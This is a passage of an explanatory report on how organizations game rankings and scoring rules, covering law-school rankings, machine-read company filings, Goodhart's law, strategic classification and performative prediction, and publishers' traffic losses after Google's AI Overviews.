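Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, which left less for applicants who needed help with fees. They also spent money on glossy brochures for the academics who filled in the opinion survey. In admissions, a few points on the entrance test came to matter more than the rest of an application. For years U.S. News counted only full-time students' scores, so some schools steered applicants with low scores into part-time programmes. Suppose five students have scores of 150, 155, 160,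 162 and 165, a median of 160. If the school moves the first two to its part-time programme, it still teaches all five students, but the median it reports rises to 162.

Schools also tried to raise their employment figures, for instance by giving unemployed graduates short-term jobs around the date when U.S. News counted them. A graduate working in a beauty salon could once count as much as one working in a law firm. U.S. News and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules. In an interview about *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), the book based on the research, Sauder called it "a continual game" and said that whenever U.S. News tries to improve a measure, "people find ways to game the measures".

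Espeland and Sauder describe two ways in which a ranking changes what it measures. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. When a school slips a few places, perhaps because of random variation in the figures, some strong applicants go elsewhere, and the school's test scores fall the next year. The second is commensuration, which means putting different things on one scale. A school that aims to train public defenders for its own region has a different purpose from Yale, but on a single scale it looks like a much weaker version of Yale.

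In *The discipline of rankings*, Sauder and Espeland use Michel Foucault's ideas to explain why law schools could not satisfy the U.S. News ranking on paper and carry on as before, as organizations often can with outside demands. The ranking exposed every school to constant scrutiny, and staff learned to judge their own work by its standards, partly from fear of falling and partly from the appeal of rising. Refusing to take part did not help much either, since U.S. News kept ranking Yale and Harvard from public records after they stopped supplying data in 2022.

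This research has no comparison group, since U.S. News ranked nearly every accredited law school. It also relies heavily on the accounts of administrators, who may prefer to blame a magazine for unpopular decisions. Schools would have competed for strong students even without the rankings. But moving low scorers to the one programme whose scores U.S. News ignored only makes sense as a response to the ranking formula.

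### Company reports written for software

Public companies in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports with the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and software now does much of the reading. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that automated downloads of these reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and that hedge funds such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma were among the heaviest downloaders.

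Cao and colleagues asked whether companies had noticed that machines were reading their reports. They studied 324,607 reports filed up to 2016. They classed an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day, and they estimated each company's machine readership from the previous year's downloads. They also scored each report on how easily a program could read it, including whether the program could separate the tables from the text.

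Companies with more machine readers filed reports that were easier for machines to read. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in the machine-readability score. The effect is fairly modest, since one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale used for downloads means nearly six times as many. Downloads by people had no such association, which suggests that companies were responding to machine readers and not just to being popular.

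A change in the software's likely scoring rule provided a sharper test. Investors' programs often judged a report's tone by counting its negative words, and for a long time the usual list of such words was a general one from Harvard. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) showed that almost three-quarters of the words it flagged in company reports, including "liability", were not negative in finance. They published a better list, which became a standard tool, and anyone drafting a report could then look up which words to avoid.

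Before 2011, companies with many and few machine readers followed similar trends in their use of the new list's words relative to those on the older Harvard list. After that, the trends diverged, and the same sixfold difference in machine downloads went with an extra drop of about ten negative words in a 10,000-word report, where the average was 163. The words companies cut most included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "alleged". Words on the Harvard list did not become rarer and may have become slightly more common, so some writers were probably replacing flagged words with unflagged ones of similar meaning.

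The study's chief weakness is that machine readers were not spread randomly across companies. Large, heavily traded companies attract more of them and may also employ more careful writers. Cao and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its size and performance. They also checked that a decline in bad events after the financial crisis, such as forced CEO departures, did not explain the result. The 2011 cutoff is less precise than it looks, because Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, though few people cited it before 2011.

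Companies that were about to raise money cut more negative words, and companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut fewer. Companies that might be sued have a good reason to keep a word like "misstatement", because a lawyer could later show that they hid the problem behind a softer word.

Some evidence suggests that the measure became less useful as companies aimed at it, as Goodhart's law predicts. Cao and colleagues report in a footnote that tone, as measured with the new list, predicted share returns less well after 2011. They caution that any predictor tends to weaken once researchers publish it and investors trade on it, so the decline doesn't prove that companies caused it.

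Two further tests covered newer software. Google's language model BERT, released in 2018, takes account of the whole sentence, so replacing one word should be less likely to change its rating. By 2019, companies whose shareholders had more expertise in AI had nevertheless reduced the share of sentences that a finance version of BERT classed as negative. The researchers also used software to rate vocal emotion in 43,462 recordings of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. Executives at companies with more machine readers sounded more positive, even after the researchers allowed for how good the results were. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, has admitted taking coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

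Analysts can now also ask an AI assistant to summarize a company's report. *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026), a guide from the public relations site Everything-PR, advises companies to attach numbers to their claims, use consistent names and describe risks specifically so that ChatGPT or Claude will not distort their disclosures. All three practices would also help human readers. The guide is evidence that companies are being offered this advice, but not that they follow it. *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Cao and Chen, 2025) gives companies a reason to disclose less, because AI tools can work out a company's strategy by combining seemingly harmless material such as earnings calls and job advertisements. A company worried about this might start leaving things out.

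### Visible rules, speed and the quality of the work

Organizations adapted in at least three of these four cases, so it was not unusual for Facebook's publishers to reshape their work around a system's signals. The pivot to video does seem unusual in scale, because some publishers replaced most of their writers, while law schools and companies mostly adjusted what they were already doing.

| Case | What organizations knew about the rule | How fast they moved | Effect on the work |
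|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook demotes engagement bait, 2017 | The kinds of post to avoid, but not how Facebook detected them | Some sites recovered in about a month | Unknown |
| Facebook demotes news, 2021–24 | That news would rank lower | No cut in posting over three years | Unknown |
| Law school rankings | The ingredients and their weights | From one yearly ranking to the next | Less aid for need, less reliable job figures |
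| Company reports | The word list from 2011, and BERT's code from 2018 | Within a year of BERT's release | Easier for software to read, with a less informative tone |

Organizations targeted a rule more precisely when they knew more exactly what it was. Law schools found the one programme that U.S. News left out, and companies dropped particular words. Adaptation to a hidden rule is also harder to detect, so these cases don't show that hiding a rule prevents such targeting. Cao and colleagues knew which words to count because Loughran and McDonald had published them. Nobody outside Facebook had such a list for the feed, so researchers counted posts and visits, which could have missed a publisher that rewrote every headline.

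The speeds are also not strictly comparable, because a news site can change its next post within the hour, while a law school admits one class a year. A site could drop its engagement bait, but outlets had little they could change in response to the demotion of news, since they could hardly stop publishing it.

None of the three Facebook studies examined the quality of the journalism, so evidence is missing where it matters most for publishers. The clearest harm is at the law schools, where scholarship money went to different people. The changes to company reports are mixed, since clean tables help anyone analysing a company but a softer word for "misstatement" helps only the company. The same group of companies made both changes in response to the same readers, so whether adaptation improves the work seems to depend on what the software measures.

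BERT complicates the distinction between visible and hidden rules. Few people could explain why it classes a given sentence as negative, but Google released the model for anyone to run. A company could test a draft on it, revise the draft and test it again as often as it liked before filing. Cao and colleagues cite press reports that some investor relations departments were already testing drafts on software of this kind. Publishers, by contrast, had to post a story and wait to see what Facebook's feed would do with it.

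## Theories of how organizations adapt to a rule they cannot see

Economists, sociologists and computer scientists have developed theories about what people do when someone else scores their work. Most assume that people respond sensibly to the numbers they have. But a sensible response to a wrong number can still do a lot of damage, as a simple budget shows.

### A sensible choice based on a wrong number

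Suppose a news site spends $100,000 a month to hold people's attention for as long as possible. Each dollar spent on text holds attention for 6 seconds, and each dollar spent on video for 4. The site measures text correctly on its own pages, but its videos play on a platform whose faulty dashboard shows 8 seconds per dollar. The site therefore moves its whole budget to video. It expects 800,000 seconds of attention a month but gets 400,000, while text would have brought 600,000.

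The error harms the site only because it is large enough to rank video above text. If the dashboard overstated video by 40 percent, it would show 5.6 seconds, and the site would stay with text and lose nothing. Any overstatement above 50 percent leads the site to move all its money to video, so a larger error makes no further difference. The 60 to 80 percent overstatement that Facebook admitted to some advertisers would be enough to mislead this site, but not one whose text did twice as well as its video.

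Suppose the platform corrects the dashboard after a year, when the site has already lost 2.4 million seconds of attention. If its old writers are still available, the site can return to text at once and lose no more. If it has dismissed them, it has to hire and train new ones, whose text might hold attention for only 3 seconds per dollar in the first six months. The site would then lose another 1.8 million seconds compared with what its old writers would have achieved, for a total of 4.2 million.

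During those six months the site would also do better by staying with video, since 4 seconds is more than 3. If it goes back to text, it loses 600,000 seconds at first and then needs three more months to make up the loss. A company that may run out of money within nine months therefore has a reason to stay with video even after it learns the truth.

The example assumes that the last dollar spent on text is as useful as the first. In practice each extra article probably adds a little less, so most sites would split their money between text and video, and a wrong number would shift only part of it. The error would also vary from video to video, as it did with Facebook's four viewers.

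### Effort moves to what someone measures

The site in this example wanted only one thing. Most jobs involve several, and some of them are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who pays a worker for several tasks at once. The worker decides how much effort to put into each. The employer cannot see the effort and sees only signals x, which depend on effort and on chance, so it pays a fixed sum β plus a bonus at rate α on each signal:

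pay = αx + β

Their main results assume that the burden of working depends only on the worker's total effort, however the worker divides it among tasks. A higher bonus for one task then draws attention away from the others. If a newspaper pays reporters by the article, they have a reason to write more articles and make fewer calls to check them.

The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the bonus should be on the task that is easy to measure. In some cases the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even though it can measure one task well. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and teaching students to write well, because the tests did not cover either. The theory may also explain why a publication pays a freelance writer by the word and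 a staff reporter a fixed wage.

Another solution is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to someone else. A newsroom could keep traffic figures away from its court reporters and have a separate team write for Facebook.

The employer in this model bears the loss when workers neglect something valuable, so it has a reason to weaken the bonus. But if a news site stops covering the council because a platform's feed doesn't reward it, most of the loss falls on the site and its readers, and the platform may not notice.

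### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A measure can also stop being useful for reasons other than neglect of unmeasured work, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

In the **regressional** form, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so the highest score usually reflects a lot of luck. A site that copies its most-viewed story of the year is probably copying one that was both good and lucky. If quality and luck contribute equally to the variation in views, and both follow a bell curve, then when a story gets 10,000 more views than average, about 5,000 of the extra views come from its quality. The follow-ups will probably get fewer views than the original, even if nobody has cheated.

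In the **extremal** case, a pattern that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. For example, a site with articles of 300 to 1,200 words may find that readers prefer the longer ones because they are more thorough. If the editor then orders 5,000 words on every subject, much of the extra length will be padding.

In the **causal** case, someone changes the measure without changing the thing it usually reflects. Recently updated pages tend to be more accurate, because editors usually update a page to correct it. A site that changes only the date makes the page look recently updated without making it more accurate.

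**Adversarial.** Someone with different aims exploits the measure, as publishers did when they posted engagement bait on Facebook. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a story from colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

A publisher can make any of the first three mistakes alone, using only its own traffic figures. In the adversarial case, the publisher usually exploits the platform's measure and makes it less reliable. Facebook's miscalculated average doesn't fit any of the four cases well, because it was wrong before anyone tried to optimize for it.

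The four types also call for different remedies. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post that proposed the types, Garrabrant suggests that someone facing only noise should still choose the option with the highest score, but use a second, independent measure to judge how good it really is. To avoid the extremal problem, one can choose an option that scores well but not so well that it lies far outside past experience. Against adversaries, Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret, but warns that this is unlikely to work against a far more intelligent opponent.

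*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the regressional type belongs under Goodhart's law, because some error is unavoidable with any imperfect measure and the law seems to be about things going unexpectedly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large; frequent extreme gaps favour the strong form.

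Online video views may well have such gaps, because a clip like the exploding watermelon can go viral for reasons that have little to do with what people want from a news site. A publisher might learn more from stories that repeatedly did fairly well than from its one enormous hit.

### Why many organizations make the same move

None of this explains why so many publishers turned to video within a couple of years. In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered a general answer, naming three pressures that make organizations in the same field grow alike. Governments and others with power over an organization can force a practice on it. Professionals with the same training and contacts bring the same ideas to different employers. And organizations that are unsure what to do copy one another. Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*,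 a podcast episode on the article, describes copying as an easy way to reduce uncertainty and avoid "sticking out in the wrong ways".

When organizations cannot see a rule, copying competitors becomes attractive, because testing what a feed favours costs money while a rival's new video studio is easy to see. Copying can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose one site moves to video because of a faulty dashboard. A second site sees the same dashboard and the first site's decision, and treats them as two independent reasons to move. When a tenth site considers the move, nine competitors seem to have confirmed that video works, but all nine decisions may stem from the same wrong number.

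DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts that organizations will become similar, but not whether they will become better or worse. Sites can copy a rival's careful corrections as easily as its clickbait. The theory is also hard to test against the pivot to video, because publishers faced the same incentives and might have made the same change without copying one another.

### Changing a page to pass a test

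Computer scientists study a narrower problem, in which a system accepts or rejects people who can change the information it uses to judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might select students by the number of books in their homes. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

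Hardt and colleagues turn this into a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A player called Contestant has features x and can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Contestant chooses the x′ that makes this as large as possible:

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant changes only if it can win acceptance for a cost below 2.

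Suppose the operator of a search system scores pages from 0 to 100 and wants to show only those that deserve at least 60. A publisher can raise a page's score without improving the page, but finds this worthwhile only if the page needs fewer than 20 extra points. If the operator sets the bar at 60, every page that deserves more than 40 gets in. If the operator anticipates this and sets the bar at 80, only pages that deserve more than 60 get in, which is almost exactly the intended result.

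However, the higher bar makes good publishers do extra work. The publisher of a page that deserves 70 has to put 1.0 units of effort, half the value of acceptance, into changes that do nothing for readers. Jury's payoff in this game counts only correct decisions, so even the best available rule by that measure can waste a great deal of effort.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change depends only on how much more the new features cost than the old ones, as with books. In tests on data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their rule beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong. They also proved that, for costs in general, getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative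 Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve them. No efficient method can always find one unless the problem classes P and PLS, which theorists expect to be different, are the same.

### Gaming and improvement

A publisher can raise a page's score by writing a better page, although the search example assumed that faking was the only way. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a scoring rule can make honest effort the better choice.

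They imagine a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. An hour of study adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If the teacher counts only the test, the student gains more by cheating than by studying. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the overall grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student does best by studying, even though it raises each mark more slowly.

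The teacher can succeed here because replacing one hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is longer than studying. If study added only 1 point to each mark, cheating and copying would take 40 minutes in total, and no weighting of the marks would persuade a student who cared only about the grade to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this and also show that if any rule that rewards higher marks can produce the effort the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum can too.

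The same reasoning applies to a restaurant on a review site. The restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food increases both reviews and visits, so a platform that counts both gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food. A news feed that counted both clicks and return visits might similarly encourage better news. For this to work, however, the platform has to know how each kind of effort affects each measure, and the restaurant has to know the rule.

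*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by cause and effect. A change is an improvement if it raises the quality the system is meant to measure, and gaming if it raises only the score. For example, an employer might favour programmers who contribute to free software because contributing correlates with skill. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers. But the employer would see the same correlation if good programmers simply tended to contribute more, and then an applicant who contributed only to get the job would raise their score without gaining any skill.

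Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. This is a problem for a search company that has plenty of data on which pages people like but much less on why. Still, a rule can sometimes encourage improvement by accident. Links from other sites are a result of good reporting, not a cause of it, but a system that rewards links can still encourage good reporting if reporting well is the cheapest way to get them. It stops doing so once a publisher can buy links for less.

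They also note that people usually judge what counts as improvement from the system operator's point of view. A news site that loses visits because it moved its answer to the first sentence could reasonably say the change was not an improvement.

### Whether secrecy protects a rule

Google told the UK's competition regulator that it should keep its rules hidden because publishers would game rules they could see, and lenders make a similar argument about credit scores. Hardt and colleagues reply that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

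In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) consider a lender that designs a rule to withstand gaming by people who know it, but then keeps the rule secret. Applicants estimate the rule from other people's results and change their applications to suit the estimate. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the lender's error rate, compared with publishing the same rule, the "price of opacity".

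A small error in guessing the bar can have a large effect. The search system described earlier sets its bar at 80 to admit pages that deserve more than 60. If publishers believe that the bar is at 78, those with pages between 60 and 78 will raise them to 78, and those with pages at 78 or 79 will leave them alone. The system will then reject every good page between 60 and 80, even though the guess was only 2 points too low. If publishers guess 82 instead, the system loses only the pages between 60 and 62, whose owners think that the bar is out of reach. The other publishers get in but raise their pages 2 points more than they needed to.

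A wrong guess about the rule may cause a new mistake, or it may correct an old one by keeping out a bad page that would have got in. Ghalme and colleagues show when the new mistakes must outnumber the corrections. Suppose the published rule gets 5 percent of pages wrong, and secrecy changes the decision on 15 percent. At most 5 of those 15 points can be corrections, so at least 10 must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 5 points.

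They also ran a simulation with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending platform. Keeping the approval rule secret added about 9 percentage points to the error rate when simulated applicants had seen only a few other people's results, and about 4 points even when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had few results to learn from, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved if they had known it. One simulated applicant would have been approved without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had been refused loans, so she changed her application and was refused.

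These figures show how the mechanism could work, but they don't measure how much secrecy harms a real lender. Nobody in the data changed an application in response to the rule, and Ghalme and colleagues treated the platform's own risk score as the truth about who was creditworthy. In some of their experiments, secrecy even reduced the error rate. Publishers, unlike loan applicants, can also revise a page and try again many times.

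The case against publishing a rule depends on how easy the signals are to fake. If each point costs 0.01 instead of 0.1 in the search example, a publisher can add almost 200 points and still benefit, so every page can clear any bar on a 100-point scale. A published rule would then be useless for telling pages apart. A secret one might still work for a while, because some publishers would not know what to fake. Replacing a word takes very little effort, and American companies dropped negative words from their reports after researchers published the list. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may be necessary in some cases.

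Ghalme and colleagues compare two versions of a rule already designed to resist gaming, so their result does not show that a company should publish a rule that is easy to game. The result also depends on the company not knowing how people will guess what the rule is. If the company can predict their guesses, it can allow for them, and a search company that watches millions of sites respond to its updates may be able to do this better than a lender.

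People may also not understand a rule even after it is published. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out that a classifier may be opaque because it is too complex, as well as because its owner keeps it private. With a complex model such as BERT, a publisher would gain more from running the model on a draft than from reading how it works, but a spammer would benefit in the same way.

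### When a prediction changes the outcome

The theories so far assume that the system chooses its rule once. Real systems retrain on new data, including pages that publishers have already changed to suit the last version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

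They write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the data that appear once people have responded to it. The model's "performative risk" is its average error on those data:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Retraining finds the settings that best fit the data the current model produced, without accounting for how the next model will change the data again. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, meaning it is already the best fit to those data.

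Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Suppose a feed predicts how well quiz posts will do, from 0 (badly) to 1 (well). If it predicts at least one half, publishers flood the feed with quizzes and people ignore them, so the correct prediction is 0. If it predicts less, only a few good quizzes appear and people enjoy them, so the correct prediction is 1. Retraining then switches the prediction between 0 and 1 forever, and it is completely wrong every time. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematical case, without the quizzes, to show that a stable model may not exist.

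They prove that repeated retraining does reach a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much a change in the model shifts the data. The loss is the formula that scores the model's errors. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its best point, and β limits how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds remove more than 99.9 percent of the distance. Roughly, retraining settles down if publishers react mildly but can fail to if they react strongly.

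**Stability and accuracy.** Another of their examples shows why a stable model may not be the most accurate one. Suppose that people click on 70 percent of video posts when the feed's predictions have no influence, but that the feed places a post higher when it confidently predicts a click, which gets the post more clicks. Each percentage point predicted above 50 adds 0.2 points to the real click rate. The feed first predicts 70 percent, which raises the real rate to 74. After retraining, it predicts 74, and the rate rises to 74.8. The process settles at 75, where the prediction and the click rate agree.

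A feed that took its own influence into account would predict about 83 percent. This would be too high, since the real rate would then be only about 77 percent, but the average squared error on individual clicks would be slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. Clicks become easier to predict as the rate moves away from 50 percent, and in this case that reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data react weakly to the model's predictions, given suitable conditions on the loss.

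Neither model is necessarily good for readers. Both definitions concern only prediction error, which a feed can reduce by making people's behaviour more predictable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that shape events and still match them so well that no efficient test can tell the predictions from the real outcomes. It treats the value of these predictors as a separate question. A feed could likewise predict exactly how many people will click on bad articles that publishers wrote because of the feed.

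Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which people change their features to get a better result. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference is that performative prediction does not model what people want. It assumes only that the data change smoothly as the model does. It can therefore be applied to publishers whose motives and costs are unknown, but smooth change is a doubtful assumption when hundreds of publishers copy one another and move at once. The theory also places strict requirements on the loss, which large neural networks generally don't meet. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) tries to avoid this problem by working with a network's predictions instead of its parameters. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates a different case,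 in which the ranking system stays fixed and creators keep adapting to it.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data whenever a company uses it. This assumption fails when publishers have dismissed their writers. If Facebook had gone back to its 2013 feed in 2018, it would not have got the same kind of articles as in 2013, because many of the people who wrote them had gone.

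## What organizations have changed since AI answers arrived

Publishers have lost a large share of their visitors from Google since it began placing AI Overviews above its search results in 2024. Researchers have measured this loss much better than they have measured how publishers responded. The most detailed study of what publishers changed covers 30 large news sites and ends in mid-2025. Later evidence is mostly interviews and announcements in which executives, who sometimes also sell advice, describe their own decisions.

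### How many visitors Google stopped sending

Visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers fell by 40 percent from July 2025 to July 2026, according to Chartbeat, whose software counts pageviews on publishers' sites. The drop was twice as steep as the year before (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported that visits from Google Discover, a personalized feed in Google's phone app, were falling faster too.

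Publishers' total traffic fell much less than their traffic from Google, which supplies only some of their readers. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) found that pageviews from Google Search fell 34 percent between December 2024 and December 2025. Pageviews from all sources fell only 6 percent, from an average of 7.64 billion a week in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, a drop Chartbeat considered normal after a year with so many elections. By the third quarter of 2026, search engines supplied 12 percent of North American publishers' pageviews, according to *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026).

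The 12 percent understates how much publishers depend on search. If someone finds an article through Google and then reads two more on the same site, Chartbeat counts one pageview as search and two as "internal". When Google stops sending that reader, the site loses all three pageviews.

Chartbeat argues that traffic is "redistributing" and not disappearing. Its best evidence is the share of visits from emails, apps and private messages, which rose from about 7 percent in 2024 to 10 percent in January 2026. It also cites a rise in internal pageviews from about 38 to 41 percent of the total at news sites, but that share can rise just because other pageviews fall. If news sites' total pageviews fell by 6 percent, as in the rest of Chartbeat's network, the internal share would have risen from 38 to about 40 percent even if the number of internal pageviews hadn't changed.

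Small publishers lost the largest share of their search traffic. Sites with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day lost 60 percent, while those with more than 100,000 lost 22 percent. These losses occurred over one year according to Chartbeat's report, but over two years according to Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news company Axios, in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (2026). AI chatbots have not replaced the lost visitors. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1 percent of pageviews.

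The Association of Online Publishers, a UK trade body, commissioned a study of eight large publishing groups. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reported that the groups' visits from Google Search fell by 7.1 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025. The forecast that visits will halve by the third quarter of 2027 assumes that they will keep falling at that rate. One quarter's change is weak evidence for a forecast, since interest in news varies with the season. But a fall of 7.1 percent a quarter comes to about 26 percent a year, and Chartbeat's publishers have since lost visitors faster than that.

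### Whether AI summaries caused the loss

Some of the loss may have come from changes to Google's rankings rather than its AI answers. Digiday's *Media Briefing* reported that 63 percent of top US news publishers became less visible in search after Google updated its ranking system in December 2025. Researchers have to watch people search to find out what effect AI summaries have.

In 2025, the Pew Research Center studied more than 68,000 Google searches by 900 American users. When a results page showed an AI Overview, people clicked on one of the Overview's cited sources in 1 percent of visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a search result in 15 percent of visits to pages without an AI Overview and 8 percent of visits to pages with one. It counted a click on an Overview's source only if the link was among the first three,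 so it may have missed a few clicks.

The gap between 15 and 8 percent doesn't prove that Overviews reduced clicks. Google may show them mostly for questions with short answers, such as how many ounces are in a pound, and people might rarely have clicked on results for those questions anyway.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomized experiment that avoids this problem. More than 1,000 people installed a Chrome extension in early 2026, and the researchers observed them for two weeks. For some of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview. The researchers report in ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy, that an Overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent and increased searches without any click by 34.5 percent. People who saw Overviews were no more satisfied with their searches. Although other websites lost visitors, clicks on Google's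 advertisements did not change (Agarwal 2026).

This 39.8 percent and Chartbeat's 40 percent measure different things. The experiment compared search pages with and without an Overview at the same time, while Chartbeat compared two summers when Google was already showing Overviews. The experimental figure also applies only to searches where an Overview appears. If half of the searches that lead people to a news site produced one, the site would lose about 20 percent of its visitors from Google. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out that Google does not publish its criteria for showing an Overview, so a site can't work out its own figure in advance.

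Google had dismissed earlier studies, saying they used flawed methods, the wrong time frames or unrepresentative searches, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Random assignment addresses much of this criticism, but the participants were all desktop users willing to install an extension, and people may behave differently on phones.

Google also maintains that AI features lead people to search more and that they send websites "higher-quality clicks", according to Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers. The experiment found no change in how often people searched over two weeks. Better clicks could make up for fewer of them, but a site that loses 40 percent of its clicks would need each remaining click to be worth two-thirds more to break even. VandeHei notes that visitors from search already tend to be more valuable than those from social media, because they came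 looking for something.

The effect may also vary between sites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) studied Wikipedia, which publishes how many visitors each article gets from search engines. It contrasts its findings with a study in which AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit, and suggests that Reddit may be unusual among the sources that Overviews use. A news site is probably more like Wikipedia, since its articles are easier to summarize than a Reddit discussion.

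### What changed at 30 large news sites

*The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) examines the loss of visitors and the publishers' response at 30 sites, including CNN, the New York Times, ESPN and the Guardian. It combines daily estimates of visits from the measurement firm SimilarWeb with browsing records from US households, old copies of the sites' pages, and job advertisements.

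Zhao and Berman used an algorithm to look for lasting shifts in visits to news sites and found the clearest one in August 2024. Visits did not collapse after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 or after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. Zhao and Berman then compared the news sites with 100 leading retail sites, reasoning that an AI summary can't replace a shop as easily as an article. Over the six months after the August shift, traffic to the news sites fell by about 13 percent relative to the retail sites, with a margin of error from 8 to 18 percent. A simpler version of the comparison showed a fall of 8 percent.

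The timing raises doubts about AI as the cause. The same algorithm found that news traffic jumped on 13 July, the day a gunman shot at Donald Trump, and dropped on 12 August, the day after the Paris Olympics ended. Part of the August drop may therefore have been the end of an unusually busy month for news. The following six months also included the Christmas shopping season, when retail sites get more visitors and news sites would seem to fall behind even if their own traffic hadn't changed. The US election in November should have had the opposite effect.

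Most of the drop was in direct visits, where people type in a site's address or use a bookmark. Visits from Google held fairly steady around August 2024, so Google's summaries probably don't explain the drop. Some people might have started asking ChatGPT for the news instead of opening a news site, but the data can't show that. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that direct visits had been collapsing for some time and that AI is not the root cause.

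Chartbeat found almost the reverse, with search visits falling and direct visits growing. The findings probably differ mainly because the studies cover different periods. Zhao and Berman's visit data end on 1 July 2025, just as Chartbeat's 40 percent fall begins, and Chartbeat observed that Google traffic declined especially sharply from the middle of 2025. The studies also cover different publishers. Zhao and Berman's sites averaged over 5 million visits a day, while Chartbeat's network includes sites with a few thousand pageviews, which lost far more of their search traffic.

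These differences don't fully resolve the conflict. If Chartbeat's 40 percent was twice the previous year's fall, its publishers lost about 20 percent of their Google visits between July 2024 and July 2025, a period that Zhao and Berman's data cover. Zhao and Berman checked Google visits mainly in the weeks around August 2024, so both findings could be right if most of that loss came later. The firms also sort visits differently. Chartbeat separates direct visits from those that arrive through apps and messages without a recorded source, some of which another firm might count as direct.

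Several of these figures appear in the press as though they measured the same thing:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat, reported by Southern | Visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Chartbeat | Pageviews from all sources | 2024 to 2025 | −6% |
| Reeves | Visits from Google Search to eight UK groups | First to second quarter of 2025 | −7% |
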